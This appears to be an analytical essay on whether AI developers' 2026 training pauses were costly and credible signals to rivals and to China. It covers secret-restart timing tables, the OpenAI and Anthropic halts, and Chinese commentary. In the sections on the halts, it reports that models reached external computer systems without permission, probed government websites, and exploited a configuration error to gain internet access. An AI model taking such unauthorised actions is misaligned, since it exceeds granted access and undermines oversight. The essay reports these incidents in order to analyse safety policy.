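The example assumes that both sides progress equally fast while training and that a rival can recover from a lead of up to 12 months, a figure chosen only for illustration. It also assumes that the rival always needs a week to restart. The table puts the gap between American and Chinese developers at nine months, the upper figure in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

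| Who restarts secretly | Original lead | Cheat's restart time | Rival notices after | Lead when the rival is training again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American firm, against another American firm | 3 months | 1 week | 2 months | 5 months |
| American firm, against a Chinese one | 9 months | 1 week | 2 months | 11 months |
| American firm, against a Chinese one | 9 months | 1 week | 4 months | 13 months, too late |
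| American firm, against a Chinese one | 9 months | 3 months | 2 months | About 8 months |
| Chinese firm, against an American one | 9 months behind | 1 week | 4 months | Still 5 months behind |

The American developer could miss four months of cheating and still be ahead, but the Chinese developer has to notice it within three. Monitoring that is fast enough for the United States may therefore be too slow for China.

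A longer restart helps only if outsiders can see the preparations. In the fourth row, the Chinese developer notices before the American one has started training, and resumes work first. If the same three months of preparation were invisible, and the Chinese developer did not notice until two months after training had resumed, the lead would grow to just over 11 months, about the same as if the American firm had restarted within a week.

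The calculation also assumes that no single model decides the race. If the model being trained would decide it, and the run was halted with two months left, the rival would have only about two months to notice a restart and respond, even if the two sides had started level.

### Why an idle American cluster may look more threatening

The example treats a month of training as equally valuable to both sides, but American developers can do much more training in a month. Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger campus has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China, and they found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

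If both sites used their chips equally well, Colossus 2 could do in a week what would take Horinger 14 weeks. If training resumed secretly at Colossus 2 and Beijing took six weeks to notice, the site would by then have done work that would take Horinger more than a year and a half. Six weeks of secret training at Horinger would equal about three days at Colossus 2.

Beijing might see an idle Colossus 2 mainly as a reserve, because the owner could turn the whole site over to one training run without taking chips away from any customer. Outsiders would then see no slowdown in service. An American official would have much less to fear from a sudden restart at an idle Horinger.

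The official would not learn much from it either. China's access to foreign cloud computing is about twelve times Horinger's capacity, based on figures ServerNews reported, so Chinese developers could keep the campus switched off and train elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without checks on cloud customers or a similar measure.

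The gap in domestic computing is likely to last. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory of this kind as China will make for it in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

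## What the developers' pauses of 2026 cost, and how rival firms responded

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their training twice, so competitors had real pauses to interpret. The first three halts followed accidents in which models had reached external computer systems without permission, and the companies stopped to repair their safeguards. In Jervis's terms, these halts were closer to indices than to signals, because competitors could learn from them even though the companies did not intend them as messages.

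### Four halts in five months

OpenAI disclosed its first halt on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while smaller training runs continued. The company's reason was that its "standards for monitoring, alignment, and security must stay ahead" of the risks of developing more capable models (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). The start date is less clear. ABC News wrote that OpenAI "would pause", but the company used the past tense, and Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the halt to July. Competitors probably heard about the halt when it was over or nearly over.

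OpenAI also brought in new monitoring tools. According to Nolan, these alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the work automatically if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time. Competitors will learn even less about the company's intentions from these automatic pauses, because no one will have decided on them at the time.

Anthropic disclosed its first halt around 1 September. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own cybersecurity tests. For several weeks it had also switched off the riskier *environments*, the simulated settings where models attempt tasks during reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it had wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen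 the sealed-off systems its models work in. Most of the reinforcement learning had restarted by the time Anthropic announced the halt. Some high-risk environments stayed off until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring.

OpenAI's second halt began around 20 September and was broader than its first because it stopped the company's internal use of its most advanced models as well as reinforcement learning on them. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the halt to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI announced the halt around 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its models had also behaved unexpectedly on government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

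OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It did not announce the restart until 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by then OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training.

A competitor that relied on OpenAI's announcements would therefore have gone 22 days without knowing that training had resumed, which is twice as long as the halt itself. If another laboratory had paused in response, it would have kept waiting during those 22 days. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. It was repairing its security and had no particular reason to keep rivals informed.

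The fourth halt was different because it followed no accident and was still going on when outsiders learned of it. Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its *alignment*, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend. Constantin (2026) adds, in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. If the delay was exactly six weeks, the run was due no earlier than 20 November, so competitors would have heard within about ten days of its planned start.

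| Halt | What stopped | Length | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July or August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | 18 August, apparently near the end or afterwards |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning and some security tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments | About 1 September, when most training had resumed |
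| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | About halfway through; OpenAI announced the restart 22 days late |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | 30 November, soon after it began |

Of the four halts, only the last gave competitors much chance to respond while it lasted, as Osgood's plan of matching steps would require.

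### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial. But the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, used its own model to estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

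Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Amodei compares six weeks with the gap between companies, which would be the right comparison if the company stopped all its research. Lifland asks how much later AI will become dangerous if one pretraining run starts late and all other research continues. If the answer is two or three days out of 42, the company keeps around 94 per cent of the progress it would have made. Its researchers can keep improving existing models and looking for better training methods, which they can presumably use when the run starts in January.

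Lifland expects more from Anthropic's trial 14-day limit on using new models for capabilities research. According to the group's model, if the company kept to this limit throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

A two-week wait before using each new model can slow a company more than a single six-week delay to a pretraining run, because the wait recurs with every model. Suppose each new model lets researchers work twice as fast as the one before, and they need 30 days with it to produce its successor. If they must wait 14 days before using it, they work at half speed for those 14 days and finish seven days' worth of work. The remaining 23 days' worth takes 23 days, so the successor arrives after 37 days instead of 30. The company loses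 another week on each later model.

These numbers are illustrative, but the loss also accumulates in Lifland's estimates. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer waiting period on the whole industry, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that to delay automated research by about two months and automated white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All of these figures are highly uncertain medians. The estimates for the longer period also assume, generously in Lifland's view, that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment, and only for models that advance the frontier. A single 14-day wait might delay it by no more than a few days.

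Amodei's figure is more relevant to a rival firm trying to win customers, because Anthropic's next product may really come out six weeks late. A foreign government afraid of what American AI might soon be able to do should pay more attention to Lifland's figure of two or three days.

The progress lost in a pause also depends on the pace of research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that speed, a complete six-week standstill would lose as much progress as a three-month one in 2025, but any research that continued during a partial pause would also produce twice as much progress as it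 would have then.

How much ground Anthropic lost to its competitors depends on how much they slowed down too. OpenAI's two halts in reinforcement learning add up to 25 days. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that OpenAI had slowed down by about as much as Anthropic. If so, the delay did little to change which of the two was ahead, and Google and other developers gained more from it than OpenAI did. A leader also loses less ground by pausing when the companies behind it are finding it harder to catch up. The same commenter suspected that the Americans felt freer to slow down because they had made *distillation*, training a model on a better model's outputs, harder for Chinese companies.

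The waiting period would distinguish a cautious developer from a racing one better than the pretraining delay does. A developer that already planned to spend two weeks checking a new model would lose little by waiting, while one rushing to have AI build its successor would be set back each time. A pretraining delay that lets research continue hardly hurts either. But outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company uses a model internally, so they would have to take its word that it was waiting.

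### Staff, releases and evaluators

Anthropic took other steps that may have set it back more. Nolan reports that it began moving about 150 product engineers onto security work in April, three months before it disclosed the accidents. According to Mills and Sabin, product teams also stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security conditions before returning to its old job. By the end of November, the company had moved dozens of technical staff out of its core capability teams and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

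These transfers slow research that the pretraining delay did not affect. A company determined to win would badly need its senior capabilities leads, so moving them is better evidence of caution than delaying pretraining for six weeks. The leads can return to their old teams as quickly as training can restart, but the company loses any work they would have done there in the meantime.

A competitor can learn more from some of the transferred staff's work than from the rest. Constantin reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A racing company would want to do that too, since a thief who copied its weights would wipe out its lead. Protecting the weights was also one of the two main reasons for the November delay. A competitor therefore can't conclude much about Anthropic's intentions from the security work, however expensive it was.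 Alignment research is somewhat more informative, although it also helps make a product that customers trust.

Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests. This has delayed some launches, which presumably cost it revenue. Competitors benefit directly from the delays, although Anthropic's own researchers may still have the models.

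In theory, the most promising step is to admit outside evaluators. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them employee-level access, which he was urging the whole industry to do, and work with the evaluators has since begun. Their role includes reporting incidents and examining how the company trains its models. Like weapons inspections, such access would harm a company with a secret programme far more than one without.

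METR's review shows that this kind of access can produce information outsiders could not have gathered. It is unclear whether publishing the result was a sacrifice. A company that wanted to look slow would not have publicized that it was developing AI twice as fast as before, but the finding may have appealed to investors.

Karpf doubts that evaluators can be independent without legal backing. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn will eventually apply for jobs there, while evaluators on similar salaries will depend on the company's own funders. Karpf compared the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts Andersen approved before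 Enron collapsed. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argued that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. If that is right, the evaluators' access is as reversible as the pause it is supposed to verify. Amodei now wants Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory for every frontier developer, which would answer part of this objection.

### What competitors said and what they did

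Karpf reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Altman had already written in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Statements like these do not bind a firm, which can make them whether or not it intends to act on them.

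More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. When the summer's halts became public, Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wondered on X whether the letter had caused them. The accidents alone seem enough to explain the halts. Still, rival companies depend on engineers who had publicly taken the same position.

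No American developer appears to have stopped training because another had. OpenAI's September halt came about a week after Amodei's essay, but a recent security failure at OpenAI could explain it. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI should become, which were proposals for the future rather than a matching delay.

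Google DeepMind seemed to be speeding up. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini model. DeepMind could not have been exploiting a delay that had not been announced, but its statement shows the competition Anthropic faced as it gave up time. By 5 December, competitors had had less than a week to respond, so they could still take a matching step.

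Competitors also had reasons not to match Anthropic that had little to do with whether they believed it. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree to. That support looked unlikely in September. Condon quotes President Trump as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China.

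Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He does not rely mainly on reassurance to bring competitors along. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in it. This could work even if the companies don't trust each other. It probably works better for practices that are fairly easy to copy than for a long halt, which sets a company back much more than the extra recruits help it.

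Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so pushes other companies to develop AI faster as well as more carefully. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

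A cautious developer could sincerely hold that view. The commenter who compared the two companies' delays gave an example in which AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if a careful company develops it quickly, but only 60 per cent if someone else does. The careful company would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone, so a competitor should not treat its failure to stop as proof that it wants to race. But a company that did want to race could give the same explanation.

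In September, Amodei thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six weeks is about a ninth of one year. Lifland, however, thinks many years are necessary and would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

### Doubts about the timing

Amodei said the run had been due in November. If true, this is evidence against the LessWrong commenter's suspicion that the delay merely fitted Anthropic's training cycle, but Anthropic had not published a schedule in advance that could confirm it. Another commenter noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time a new Congress took office, and feared a trick. Amodei's essay was largely a request for legislation, so the delay may well have been meant to help persuade lawmakers. A delay made for that reason could still be genuine, but a less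 cautious company would have the same reason to delay.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public when they disclosed their summer halts. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a record $81 billion offering. The company announced the delay 11 days later, too late to help sell those shares, but their price rose 15.9 per cent that day.

Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, but it hardly suggests that they saw it as a serious loss. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate history*, a fictional scenario on LessWrong, describes a future halt that costs the company perhaps $2 billion of its value every day. An insincere company would find it hard to copy such a halt, but a company racing to develop AI would gladly announce a short delay if investors rewarded it. Karpf had pointed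 out in September that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to postpone the share sale, which would have been a more obvious sacrifice.

Staff might expose a public lie, and since Anthropic's listing, American shareholders can sue over false statements that affect the share price. Both risks make Anthropic's claim that it has not started pretraining more credible, but they do not help a competitor judge why Anthropic delayed it.

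Another reader of StanislavKrym's post did not expect Amodei to announce a fake pause at present, because he would lose people's trust for very little gain. That reader made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. Competitors have the most to fear in those months, so an honest delay in 2026 is limited evidence of what the company would do then. Patell and Guest's power shift problem has the same form.

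### Anthropic's earlier restraint

Anthropic had delayed a release once before, and CSET classed that delay as an installment cost. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude did not stop rivals from racing. The forum post *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent?* notes that Musk founded another competitor, xAI, on 9 March 2023, before Claude was out, and calls Anthropic's plan for a race to the top a failure. But the episode is a poor test of whether restraint can reassure competitors. Anthropic explained the delay publicly only when it was nearly over, so most of the companies it might have influenced did not know it was holding anything back.

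Anthropic's early restraint also came with assurances that did not last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as a frontier model. The other post dates the change to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a few months later, in June 2024. Critics who agree that Anthropic abandoned the assurance disagree about when, as is common with unwritten promises.

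In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the promise to pause unilaterally in the third version, published in early 2026. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the new text, the company replaced firm barriers to releasing models with case-by-case arguments that the benefits of a release outweighed the risks. The critic was glad that Anthropic had admitted it could not keep the old commitments, but complained that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

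This makes the two halts that followed more informative in one respect. When a company stops under a rule, competitors learn mainly that it follows its rules. Anthropic delayed its pretraining run after giving up the rule, so competitors can infer more about what its leaders wanted at the time. But they have less to go on in predicting its next decision. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely does not help them much, since only the company can say what it believes. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that are not obvious.

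The revised policy may still contain a promise to delay. The LessWrong scenario quotes a clause under which Anthropic must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a lead. If the quotation is accurate, a competitor two months behind could expect Anthropic to wait up to two months in an emergency, but one that had already caught up could expect no delay. Anthropic would presumably judge the size of its own lead.

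## How China has read American moves to slow AI

Chinese officials, state media and researchers have said a lot since June about American proposals to slow AI. Almost all of their comments were about essays and appeals, and hardly any were about the four halts in training. These comments therefore show how people in Beijing respond when Americans talk about slowing down, but are only indirect evidence of how they would respond if Americans stopped.

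### Before Amodei's September essay

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report proposing that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together. Less than two weeks later, academics in Shanghai examined the company's motives in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares three days before the proposal and released two new models five days after it. They also thought a company could claim to have slowed down while continuing development internally, because no independent body could check.

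The Fudan academics were just as sceptical about an earlier decision that did threaten Anthropic's income. Early in 2026 the American Defense Department asked the company to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The company went to court, saying it stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. The academics mentioned these losses but presented the refusal as part of a safety story that strengthened Anthropic's brand. Observers who reason this way can accept that a sacrifice was large and still not be reassured by it.

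Around the end of August, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published a post with two conditions for talking to the United States about AI. The two sides would have to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington would first have to prove that its rules bind American companies too. The broadcaster suggested, in the form of a question, that the United States should investigate companies such as Anthropic, publish its rules and require outside audits before asking China to restrict anything. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the post and reports that many observers took it as a statement of Beijing's terms.

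In signaling terms, the broadcaster was asking Washington to tie American companies' hands, which a voluntary pause does not do.

The Center for American Progress argues that the United States had already taken most of the steps toward a slowdown. The government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and had persuaded OpenAI to limit a release, but it had not restricted downloadable Chinese models. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028. But the federal rules are secret, so Chinese officials cannot confirm that they bind anyone.

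### The foreign ministry's two answers

Amodei's essay of 12 September called for slower development but also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. News reports disagree about which Chinese ministry replied. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributed the reply to the commerce ministry. The Associated Press reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) that the foreign ministry answered the essay, and that the commerce ministry was rejecting a separate American accusation about distillation. *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (Sina, 2026) reproduces the foreign ministry's questions and answers, which support the Associated Press's account.

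On 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. In the English version, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition served nobody's interest. The Chinese phrase translated as "fear-mongering" means something closer to "spreading various threat narratives". Given that wording and the question, Guo may have been objecting mainly to the description of China as the threat, although the English sounds like a dismissal of warnings about AI.

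His answer to Bloomberg the next day was milder. This time the reporter asked about the slowdown itself and the danger that AI could help people make biological weapons. Guo replied that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly governments had to improve their safeguards against losing control of it. He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, released the day before. He also said a few countries or companies could hardly produce a workable solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel.

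Guo spoke for the government, so his two answers carry more weight than anything in the newspapers. He did not accept or reject a slowdown in either one.

### Global Times

The state-run tabloid Global Times was much harsher. Its editorial writers called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused him of trying to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global AI governance, according to the Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). They added that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so even they treated that risk as real.

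The paper's news articles that week relied on Chinese experts, few of whom hold any official position. One article, republished by People's Daily Online as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), counted 12 references to China in Amodei's essay and quoted his hope that restrictions would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, thought it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models.

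*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, another telecoms specialist, as saying, "No company will actually slow down." He thought each company wanted the others to slow down while it kept going.

Two days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued that a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would act accordingly. It listed Anthropic's commitments to spend on computing power, including $35 billion with one supplier, $45 billion with another and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. This was the best argument in the newspaper's coverage. The commitments would give strong reason to doubt a promise to train less for years, but less reason to doubt a promise of a short delay.

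### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese experts discussed the subject again on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on slowing AI, at a forum in Hong Kong run by universities there, in Beijing and in Singapore. The state news agency's report, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), covered speeches about trust and Hong Kong's role as a meeting place but left out the argument over slowing down. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) retold that argument from the South China Morning Post.

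Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said "development is paramount" and thought regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, not powerful people with their own interests. Neither spoke for the government, though Gao is fairly close to it through his committee seat.

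Both accepted some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wanted to require companies to report accidents. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, warned that a company may not know in advance when its model will cross a limit. That warning could support stopping early, but Kanchwala does not report that Xue argued for it.

### Almost nobody has responded to the halts themselves

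OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed halts in training by the time Amodei's first essay appeared. Yet Global Times cited the Wall Street Journal as evidence that Anthropic had neither paused nor slowed its work, and said the same of OpenAI. The reporters may not have known about the halts, or may have thought them too minor to count, with some reason, since most of the work had restarted.

Anthropic's November delay is a better test, but it was only five days old on 5 December. By then Amodei and Altman had written that their companies had slowed down internally, and Altman said that this had been a real competitive disadvantage. In Kanchwala's account, the speakers in Hong Kong rejected the call for everyone to slow down but did not discuss whether the two companies had done so or how much it had set them back.

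The clearest Chinese reaction to an actual halt is the 爱范儿 article that called Anthropic's delay a considerable sacrifice, but that outlet does not speak for the government. No Chinese official appears to have commented publicly on any of the four halts. The public record does not show whether Beijing found them mildly reassuring, dismissed them or paid them no attention.

### Why a larger sacrifice might not persuade Beijing

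Amodei asked for a slowdown and for tighter controls on China in the same essay. A cautious American could sincerely want both, since a country with a longer lead can slow down further without being overtaken. But an American who meant to race would also want China to have fewer chips, so the request does not help Beijing tell the two apart. The controls also hurt China whatever the motive behind them. Even if Chinese officials were certain that Anthropic would keep to a mutual slowdown, they would still expect American chip policy to leave them further behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a research and cultural organisation, told the Associated Press that Beijing's question is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

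That question became more pressing in November. The US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new limits extended to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

Beijing also had little reason to treat a company's restraint as American policy, because the American government was publicly rejecting restraint. On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The day after the essay, Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The same week, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China.

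Chinese commentators were nevertheless quick to treat the company's less friendly proposals as American policy. Stan remarked that Beijing had responded to a chief executive's personal post as though it came from the White House. The experts in Qi's article thought the companies' "slow down" and the officials' "no moratorium" both served to contain China. On this view, the American state gets no credit for companies' restraint, although it is blamed for what they say against China.

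That is less unfair than it sounds. The US government had adopted the chip controls and rejected the slowdown, so Beijing could learn about American policy only from the half of Amodei's essay on chip controls. Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department might have persuaded Chinese officials that the company was independent of Washington. But the more independent a company is, the less others can infer from its pause about what its government will do.

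The third difficulty is that the United States is ahead. Ma thought a leader who finds it harder to stay in front will naturally want everyone else to slow down. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan, told Global Times that compulsory tests and audits would slow newer companies more than established ones, which can afford them. A pause that leaves the American lead intact fits this suspicion however much American developers sacrifice, much as the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985 fitted the American suspicion that Moscow had already finished its tests. To disprove it, an American developer would have to stay paused until Chinese developers had nearly caught up, which Amodei has ruled out.

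### How much public statements reveal

These difficulties would matter less if Chinese officials privately thought better of the American proposals than state media coverage suggests. State media have reasons to attack such a proposal whether or not it is sincere. Hostile coverage may weaken the case for chip controls, defend Chinese companies, and let China demand more in return for its cooperation.

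A hostile editorial is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they find an American proposal reassuring, and that Global Times would attack it 80 per cent of the time if they were reassured and 95 per cent of the time if they were not. An attack would then lower the chance that they were reassured only to about 17 per cent. Praise would be far more informative because it would be unusual.

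Texts that explain policy to officials and party members are probably a better guide, and some of them express fears like Amodei's. At the opening of a new international AI organisation sponsored by China, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for a system to manage AI's security risks. An essay published in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

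These statements make it hard to argue that the party regards loss of control as an American marketing story. They do not show that the party trusts Americans or would slow down. A government that fears AI may conclude that it needs the best AI to protect itself. The two countries may also mean different things by "loss of control." Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, has found that Chinese writers define the term in many ways.

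### What the two governments agreed in 2026

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Bessent said there that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He said they could hold such talks because the United States was "in the lead". By that reasoning, an American pause would make talks harder by shrinking that lead.

Officials discussed AI on the weekend before Xi visited Washington in September to meet Trump again, after conflicting reports about whether they would. Citing a White House fact sheet, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting by November. They would also open a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, though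 Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. China confirmed both steps in a one-page statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi stressed human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to involve exchanging good practice for testing advanced models before release and preventing misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow development. Trump and Xi met for a third time on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved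 in any major military action that uses AI. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

The dialogue may have stalled. Kanchwala reports that its status was unclear in early December and that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress had listed five things they might achieve. Only the first has clearly happened:

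| Proposal | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| A channel for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed, but without a public definition of an incident |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down | None announced |
| A working group on slowing AI, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with no confirmed November meeting |
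| A joint declaration that both sides should publish research on alignment and control | None announced, though Bessent expected to exchange testing methods |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control and slowing AI | Separate statements, neither promising to slow down |

The incident channel could still help with a pause if governments used it to tell each other when a large training run had stopped or restarted. Rivals would then not have to wait for the company to announce it, as they had to with OpenAI in October. This would work only if Washington knew what its companies were doing and Beijing believed what Washington told it.

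### Whether the United States should pause first

Lifland thinks the United States should pause first, to buy time and show that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement with Beijing. He thinks it will probably need one because its lead over China is much shorter than the many years of slower progress he considers necessary. If the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race whatever happened, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. The plan therefore depends on the pause being reversible.

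Such a pause would avoid some of the weaknesses of the halts so far. It would stop research as well as training runs, and the government would presumably have to order it, so Beijing could treat it as American policy. It would also use up the American lead. A country that had a nine-month lead and meant to race would be very reluctant to spend six months negotiating. Beijing might be less impressed by the fallback plan, in which the United States would also look for ways to slow China down, especially since some Chinese officials already see the slowdown as containment.

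Bessent and Johnson argue that China would keep developing AI even if the United States slowed down. If they are right, the United States would lose some of its advantage and get nothing in return. Gao's remarks in Hong Kong support this view, and Amodei told CBS News that the possibility of China refusing to slow down was the "toughest dilemma" in his own proposal.

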